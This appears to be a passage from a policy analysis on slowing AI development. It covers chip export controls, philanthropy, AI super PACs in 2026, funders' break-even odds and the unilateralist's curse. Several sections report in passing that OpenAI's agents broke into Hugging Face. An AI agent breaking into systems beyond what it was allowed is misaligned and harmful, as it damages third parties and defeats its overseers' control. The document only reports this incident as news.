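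The national funds give a rough estimate of how much state money the controls added. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might account for the other 44 billion, or about $6 billion. This could be too low, because the second fund may already have been partly a reaction to US restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. The estimate also leaves out local government spending and private investment. Still, most of the central government's money fits a plan that predates 2022.

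The controls had a clearer effect on demand for Chinese chips. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei or Cambricon. State subsidies for chip factories couldn't make these companies want the domestic chips. When the US government cut off access to Nvidia's best chips, it gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and their customers' engineers had to make the domestic chips work. Cambricon's growth is hard to explain without this change.

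That alone does not mean the controls backfired, because they give China more compute only if its extra domestic output exceeds the foreign chips it lost. In 2025 Huawei made far fewer chips than the number of H20s Nvidia had sold the year before, and the H20 was much weaker than the chips China would have bought in a free market. The controls therefore probably slowed Chinese AI in their first years. The effect will reverse if Chinese factories eventually produce more than China would otherwise have imported and made, so someone who expects dangerous AI by 2030 has more reason to favour the controls than someone who expects it in 2045.

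Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so developers in every country could copy them. But efficient training saves money, so developers would have looked for some of these methods anyway.

### The gap between the two countries' models

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* showed an even narrower gap. On a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing the models' names, the leading American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But these comparisons mostly involve everyday questions, which a model can answer well without being near the frontier in research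 or programming.

Epoch's survey implies that the United States had five times as much compute as China. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, then by the delay formula a country with a fifth of the compute should be twelve months behind, all else being equal. A gap of seven months corresponds to only about a 2.6-fold disadvantage in compute. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by using rented and smuggled chips, learning from published research, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. They may also devote a larger share of their compute to their best models.

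None of these estimates measures what the controls achieved, because China might have been behind without them. If Chinese developers would have had twice as much compute in a free market, then at the same growth rate the controls delay them by about five months. To delay them by a full year, the controls would have to deny them four-fifths of the compute they would otherwise have had.

### The rules and sales of 2026

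Washington loosened the controls before tightening them again. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, shipments to China were capped at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and a 25% tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that officials hoped such sales would slow China's drive for chip independence while still denying it Nvidia's newest chips.

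By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a House committee, as reported by Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000. But Beijing held back most of the imports to protect its own chipmakers. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained only around 10,000 each. For most of 2026, Beijing was limiting China's supply of these chips at least as much as Washington was. Beijing had learned from the controls how risky it was to depend on Nvidia, but it had preferred domestic chips even before them.

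In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of exports to China, had left as chief executive the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The US approvals were still in place, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on the older chips were needed.

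Since 19 November, a new American rule has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That limit, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is less than 1% of what xAI's Colossus had when it opened. The rule also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but which nobody enforced. The details may change, because the government is taking comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

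Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Nvidia expected no loss because other customers were waiting for the chips, but the investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 to 62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). That is 10 to 14% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest rate. The rule could therefore keep more chips from Chinese developers than a $43 billion purchase would keep from everyone, at little direct cost to the US government. But if Nvidia is right, the same chips would all go to other buyers, many of them American, and the rule would change who leads without slowing AI overall.

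China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi Jinping held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* explains why Beijing might hesitate: new limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, would wreck the two countries' trade truce. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that on 1 December China began enforcing tougher rules on its companies' investments abroad, and that it accused Washington of "smearing" its business environment after a US warning to American firms. It is too early to tell whether the November rule has brought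 more money into Chinese chipmaking.

### What philanthropists have tried

Founders Pledge has supported track 2 talks, in which scientists, former officials and other experts meet without representing their governments. It gave $100,000 for Brookings Institution talks on military AI and €115,000 for meetings on AI and biological weapons, which began in Thailand in May 2024. It also recommended FAR.AI, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements.

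The hope behind unofficial talks is that experts will correct exaggerated fears and work out technical solutions that their governments can later adopt. The main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together Western and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Founders Pledge credits them with contributing to the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile defence treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista drew on Soviet sources and also found that such scientists influenced the Soviet government when they had access to its leaders. Pugwash is a favourable example, though, since many unofficial talks have no visible effect on any treaty.

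Evidence for the AI talks is thinner. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an official channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Unofficial talks may have helped bring this about, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which gave both governments a more obvious reason to talk. Founders Pledge itself lists as an open question how much it matters whether unofficial talks lead to official ones.

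It also considers whether talks could speed up the race by revealing a rival's progress. It argues that more information is generally better, because a government that knows little about its rival assumes the worst. That holds when the rival is weaker than feared, as in the missile gap, but an expert who learns that the other side is ahead will have a reason to urge their own government to spend more. Talks about how to verify restraint carry less of this risk than talks about capabilities.

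John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, argues that foundations should talk about AI as a shared responsibility rather than an arms race. In February 2025, MacArthur joined governments and companies in launching Current AI, a $400 million foundation for international collaboration. Palfrey offers no evidence that these efforts have affected the race, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to change its chip policy because of them.

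Philanthropy may have had more influence on the export controls. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. A year later two of the centre's researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, proposed controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, and Khan later worked on technology policy at the White House. Security officials had their own reasons for the 2022 rules. But if the controls keep $10 billion of chips a year from Chinese developers and the centre's work accounts for just 1% of that, its work blocks $100 million of chips a year, nearly twice the original grant. Some donors who want calmer relations with China have therefore helped pay for the research behind a policy that Beijing calls economic coercion.

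## Can spending on warnings and political campaigns backfire by drawing attention?

A public warning or an election campaign works only if many people notice it, and some of them may react in ways the funder didn't want. People who read that AI could become extremely powerful may decide to build it. Voters who learn who paid for a campaign may conclude that it serves the donor's private interests. Companies that feel threatened may pay for a larger campaign of their own. Research on export controls, by contrast, can influence officials without most voters hearing about it.

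### Warnings that attract builders

Anyone who believes a warning that AI could become powerful enough to overthrow a government can also see how useful that AI would be to whoever controls it, whereas a warning about asbestos gives nobody a reason to use more asbestos. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for cases where drawing attention to a dangerous idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public.

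In 1999, for example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. By then, al-Qaeda had tried and failed to produce anthrax weapons.

For AI, the best-known evidence is a February 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that AI smarter than people could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

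The claim about DeepMind is the easiest to check. Peter Thiel was one of the main donors to Yudkowsky's institute, which held an annual conference. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg attended in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, and Thiel's fund invested about £1.4 million in their company. So a donor who had paid for warnings about AI found an AI company to invest in. But Yudkowsky did not give the founders the idea of building AI. Legg traces his forecasts to a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Hassabis had worked on AI for computer games as a teenager.

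The argument that warnings about AI helped create OpenAI rests partly on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Musk recommended it within weeks of publication and compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015, a few months before he and Musk planned OpenAI. They feared Google's lead because they already believed that AGI would give enormous power to whoever built it. Writing on superintelligence therefore probably affected when OpenAI started and who started it.

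Altman may have exaggerated, since crediting a fierce critic of his company made OpenAI look like the heir to the critic's ideas. Money would have flowed into AI anyway once deep learning, the method behind today's systems, began to succeed in 2012. Google and Facebook had hired leaders of that field by the end of 2013. The warnings also persuaded many of today's safety researchers to start working on AI safety. Without the warnings, some AI companies might have started later, but with far fewer people trying to make their systems safe.

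### The 2023 pause letter

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

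No major developer announced a pause. In April Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google merged its two main AI labs that month, and Musk announced xAI in July.

Politicians paid more attention to AI that same year. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November.

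The letter may have caused little of this. ChatGPT came out four months before it and GPT-4 eight days before, and those two products are enough to explain the investment and much of the alarm. Musk had also already incorporated xAI. The evidence that the letter sped up AI is therefore weak. It more plausibly influenced politics, because it put the idea of a slowdown on front pages around the world, but ministers were also meeting the heads of AI companies that spring.

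Some critics thought the letter promoted the companies it was meant to restrain. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that its talk of powerful "digital minds" spread hype and drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Such talk may well have excited investors, but the tens of millions of people already using ChatGPT gave them much better evidence of AI's commercial value.

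### Poorly executed outreach

People who proposed more outreach in 2022 knew that clumsy attempts could discredit the safety community. Orpheus16 and colleagues quoted another forum writer, Habryka, who thought earlier advocates had distorted their arguments to fit the format of machine-learning papers. He said this led some readers to believe that OpenAI had already aligned its language models.

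Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was more pessimistic in the comments. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave an argument that he did not consider clearly flawed. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could give such an argument. He therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread mostly bad arguments and probably do more harm than good. He similarly objected to public demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving, because he expected the most viral demonstration, rather than the most accurate, to dominate the debate.

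Bad arguments can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Shah gave the example of people who decide AI is unreliable, agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons, and then ignore the general-purpose models that worry him more. Another commenter thought he undervalued a general sense that AI risk is real. Shah accepted that this sense could make people more willing to slow down, but he disliked a strategy that depended on "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs".

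His objection is especially serious for a very large donor. A few dozen skilled speakers can use only a few million dollars a year, so a donor who wants to spend $100 million on outreach must also pay people who make the case badly.

In January 2024 another commenter, looking back on the discussion, wrote that educated, left-leaning people online now saw talk of extinction as fake hype that helped AI companies capture their regulators. This was one person's impression, but similar suspicions were already causing trouble for donors in Washington.

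### Money that looks like a private agenda

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy staff in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that these staff might shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes and steer them towards licensing rules that would protect leading developers. Politico also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

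Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the donor did not select the fellows or decide where they worked, and Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda. Congress has hosted fellows paid by outside organisations since the 1970s, when scientific societies began sending researchers there. The defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a donor can influence what Congress works on without choosing the fellows, by paying for more specialists in AI than in other subjects.

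That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had helped draft Biden's executive order, and that it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. In a letter the same month, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties questioned how the government's standards agency planned to choose outside groups for AI safety research, and criticised the quality of work in the field. Press reports linked the letter to a planned partnership with RAND.

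OpenAI also wanted to know who was funding its critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, it sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News. One of them, Encode, had sponsored SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode's support in court for part of Musk's case raised fair questions about whether Musk was backing the group. Encode denied taking Musk's money.

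Small organisations had to spend time and pay legal fees to deal with the demands, but the demands also brought Encode sympathetic press coverage. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair did not "seem great".

Anthropic gave the advocacy group Public First Action two gifts of $20 million each. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first as money for election campaigns. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second in July, it said the group could not use either gift to influence an election. This restriction achieves less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education that other donors would otherwise have funded, which frees their money for elections.

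Anthropic had already defended its motives when it announced the first gift, saying that the policies it supported would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). Both points are fair, but a rule that burdens a company can still help it if its rivals are less prepared to comply.

AI company employees' wealth attracted suspicion before most of them had given any of it away. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (August 2026) noted that staff who had just asked the White House for help slowing AI were about to become very rich. It predicted that well over $100 billion would reach philanthropy, much of it through effective altruism. It described effective altruism as a movement that asks Americans to care less about America.

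Staff at AI companies had already given more than $450,000 directly to Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. A group funded partly by AI workers spent another $2.5 million supporting him. One reader commented that Anthropic's support made Bores less credible on AI. Micah Lasher, who beat him, promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of the big AI companies interested in the race.

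### The super PACs of 2026

Safety advocates' campaigns for state AI laws helped provoke a well-funded opponent. By August 2025, they had spent two years promoting such laws, including New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, started that month. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future's organisers told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were building a counterforce to people who wanted to slow AI down.

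Leading the Future then provoked its own opponent, the Public First network, which launched a few months later and outspent it in the midterm elections. The spending totals and election results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards for AI |
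| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million barred from use in elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Money raised or promised | $140 million | More than $80 million by June 2026, then $20 million from Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

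Public First reported its spending figure itself. The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs, but it covers just House and Senate races. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributed half of Public First Action's $80 million to Anthropic. However, the group had reached that total before Anthropic's second gift, so Anthropic's share was about a quarter at that point and at most 40% afterwards.

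The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and super PACs concerned with AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. Lasher won by about four points. He also had at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, so the two sides had roughly equal funding. The governor and the district's retiring representative had endorsed Lasher.

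The attacks may have helped Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, they gave Bores 31% and Lasher 68%. In polls, Bores's nine-point deficit in April shrank to a gap of four points or less in May. According to Transformer, the attacks brought him national press coverage, much of it positive. But his allies were also advertising heavily, and both men's odds would have risen as other candidates faded.

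The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, more than twice what Leading the Future had spent against Bores, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action's organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. OpenAI staff protested so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Lasher, who won the seat, supports a national moratorium on building data centres.

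Both networks then largely stayed out of close races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The next table shows some of the main races. The sums come mostly from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and, for Illinois, from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

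| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Illinois House seat, Democratic primary | Over $1 million for Melissa Bean | None reported | Bean won |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | None reported | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
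| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | About $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th, House | About $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | About $0.9 million for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st, House | About $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None reported | Flint lost |

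### What the money achieved

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often than Public First's, but many ran in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such a record can be. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. Most of those super PACs' money in these races came from the crypto industry.

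Voters' anger about AI probably influenced some results. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Annie Andrews used the industry's support for her opponent, Graham, against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a national swing to the Democrats that reached even Texas. Most Republicans in the closest races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them, so party probably mattered more than AI money.

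A 2018 review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman supports this reading. They estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice in a general election, when most voters follow their party, but found larger effects in primaries. Foushee's narrow primary victory is therefore a more plausible success for AI money than any general-election result in the table.

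Super PACs also hope to frighten politicians who haven't yet taken a position. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other politicians took notice. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. Leading the Future's attack on Bores doesn't seem to have frightened many candidates either. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House with Public First's help, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry.

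Candidates also did not always side with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, Leading the Future needs much less than a majority to succeed. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 friendly senators can block one. Public First has to win over both chambers and probably the president. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and its votes will be better evidence of what each side's spending achieved than the election results are.

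By the delay formula, Public First's $63 million would buy less than half an hour of delay if spent on chips. If a campaign instead raised the chance of a law that would delay AI by a month, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would add about 43 minutes of expected delay. A backlash that lowered the chance by the same amount would cancel that gain. Public First did not campaign for a general slowdown, though Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

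### Support for restraint

Attention also produced the broadest call for restraint so far. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

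The signatories asked for much less than those of 2023. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause. Supporting such a statement required little of the companies and let them call for restraint while continuing to compete.

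Recent events probably did more than any campaign to attract the signatures. OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll in November that AI would do more harm than good, after a year of cyberattacks and disputes over data centres. Safety advocates had spent years explaining why something like the Hugging Face attack might happen, but they did not cause these events.

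Some signatories had also helped speed up AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, which built free language models partly so that safety researchers could study them. Warnings can lead the same person first to build AI and later to ask for limits on it. A funder will misjudge the effect of the warnings by counting only the new laboratories or only the signatures.

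Shah predicted in 2022 that people would take AI risk much more seriously as AGI became "more visceral" to them. Altman later called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had read warnings about superintelligence for more than a decade and built OpenAI anyway, but within days of OpenAI disclosing the attack, he told reporters he had discussed with the White House the need to slow AI.

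## How should a funder decide when the direction of the effect is unclear?

A chip purchase, a new developer or a political campaign can each speed AI up when its funder meant to slow it down. Before paying for one, a funder can work out how confident of success she would need to be. Suppose that success would delay dangerous AI by b days and a backfire would bring it forward by h days. If p is the chance of success and a backfire is the only other outcome, the project gains time on average only when

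**p > h / (b + h).**

If success gains 10 days (b = 10) and a backfire loses 30 (h = 30), the chance of success must be above 75% for the project to gain time on average. Many projects would change nothing, because replacement would cancel their effect. If that outcome is also possible, success has to be more than three times as likely as a backfire. A project with a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of backfiring would gain 1.5 days on average. If the chance of backfiring were 15%, it would lose 1.5 days.

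### What the break-even odds leave out

The formula gives every day equal weight, but a funder who places extra value on end time would not. If each of the 30 days lost is worth four times as much as each of the 10 days gained, the required chance of success rises to 92%. If each day gained is instead worth four times as much as each day lost, it falls to 43%.

The formula also leaves out which developer leads. Suppose a funder would give up 20 days of delay to keep a reckless developer from taking the lead. If a backfire would put that developer ahead, the loss grows from 30 days to 50, and the required chance of success rises to 83%. If the project slows only careful developers, success could also put the reckless developer ahead. Success would then be worth minus 10 days, and the project would not be worth funding at any chance of success.

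The money also has other uses. If a safety grant of the same size would certainly do as much good as two days of delay, the required chance in the original example rises from 75% to 80%.

The hardest number to estimate is h, because the reaction to a project can be much larger than the project. If one backfire in a hundred started a race that brought dangerous AI three years closer, that possibility alone would add 11 days to h. Small disagreements about remote possibilities can therefore decide whether a project looks good or bad, which is one reason people still dispute Tallinn's investment in Anthropic.

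### When any one funder can go ahead

A careful funder may still be the wrong person to trust with the decision if others have looked at the same project and declined. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people who can each take some action alone. Each estimates its value with some error, and the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. If ten funders each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is

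**1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.**

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Only one of the many people who could have introduced rabbits had to decide to do it.

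Real funders read the same research and consult the same experts, so their mistakes are not independent. If each of ten funders has a 10% chance of wrongly funding a project, and they always make the same mistake, the chance that at least one funds it is only 10%. The project's cost also matters. If mistakes are independent but only three funders can afford the project, the chance that at least one wrongly funds it is 27%. If three of the ten must share the cost, the chance that enough of them wrongly agree to fund it is 7%. The high cost of capital-intensive interventions is therefore a partial safeguard, although new AI fortunes are weakening it.

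The table compares decision rules for ten independent funders who each judge a project correctly 90% of the time.

| Who must agree | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Any three | 7% | Almost 100% |
| Any six | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten | Almost 0% | 35% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse. When every funder must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and most good projects go unfunded. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto power of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

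### Discussion, caution and deference

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should first share their evidence and reasoning. This would probably correct many mistakes, but some disagreements would remain. Discussion can also backfire. If a funder tells others that she plans to buy chips, sellers may raise their prices.

A funder can also discount her own estimate without talking to anyone. She asks what the project would be worth if hers were the highest estimate, since that is when her decision matters most. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where projects are worth zero on average and the errors in people's estimates are as large as the real differences between projects. A lone funder should then back any project she estimates to be worth more than zero. With two possible funders, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above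 zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation.

The remaining remedy is for a funder to follow the majority's judgment even when she still disagrees. Funders could hold a vote, or each could go ahead only if she expected a majority to approve. It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to act leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. A vote among donors with AI fortunes would have this problem, since it would leave out most people who refused to work for AI companies or invest in them.

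Deference can also block good projects. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most officials with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already hold people back too much. These cases are weak precedents for a funder because the people who opposed Schindler and Tubman did not share their aims. The curse concerns people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Successful rebels are also easier to remember than people like Austin.

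The objection does apply to small experiments. Stuart Armstrong notes that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says that future AI is all three. A $1 million study of chip prices is like the drug molecule because others will check it before anyone acts on it, whereas a $43 billion chip purchase gets no such check once the funder has made it.

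### Ways to limit a backfire

Funding in stages helps when a small first payment can show how others will react. In the original example, a funder who puts the chance of success at 70% should refuse, because she would expect to lose two days. If she can first run a trial that predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, and goes ahead only after a good result, she can expect to gain 3.8 days. Stages help most against replacement and rising prices, which she can observe before she spends more. They help much less if rivals react to the whole plan as soon as they hear of the first payment. Stopping later payments also won't undo her help to a developer that is already established. By the time Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI was due for its full review, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

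A commitment that binds only if others join protects careful developers from losing ground to rivals. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, explains why this might be enough. In his example, building superintelligence alone creates a 50% risk of extinction, while going slowly together creates a 10% risk, so each side has a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, as in Grace's arms-race model. But a government or company that doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway, and a single holdout can block the agreement. For the funders in the table, requiring eight of ten to join instead of all ten would raise the chance of a good agreement from 35% to 93%, but this helps only if the two that stay out can't catch up.

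Outside review can reveal errors that the funder's staff missed, and it makes a hidden agenda less likely. It offers little protection if the reviewers depend on the funder's grants or learned the subject from the same few experts. It also doesn't stop rivals from reacting.

A funder who states publicly when she would stop can more easily abandon a failing project after she has spent heavily on it. For example, she could promise to stop buying chips if suppliers announced new factories above a certain size. But suppliers who profited from her purchases would have a reason to delay the announcement, and stopping would not remove factories they had already begun to build.

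A funder can also help build the means to slow AI down without using them yet, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". These include trained inspectors, legal powers and technology for checking what data centres are doing. Careful developers keep their lead and no overhang forms, because nobody slows down until the evidence is stronger. Building the brakes could still alarm a government that expects its rival to control them. Developers might also take greater risks if they believed someone could stop them in time.

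### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes in detail how governments could build and use such brakes. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 and calls it "Plan A". It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when the group otherwise expects it, to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors and a co-author of the 2022 "buying time" essays, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look*).

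Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would send inspectors to the few companies that design and make AI chips, and use sales records to trace the chips already sold. The governments would move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres that both sides could monitor, using technology that would take one or two years to develop. Both countries would then raise a limit on AI capability at the same rate until AI matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would pause there and use the AI systems to work on alignment before allowing anything more powerful.

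Alexander also sees risks in going too slowly. The deal could collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did within about two years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a small hidden laboratory could train a dangerous system. The plan also assumes that each side could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

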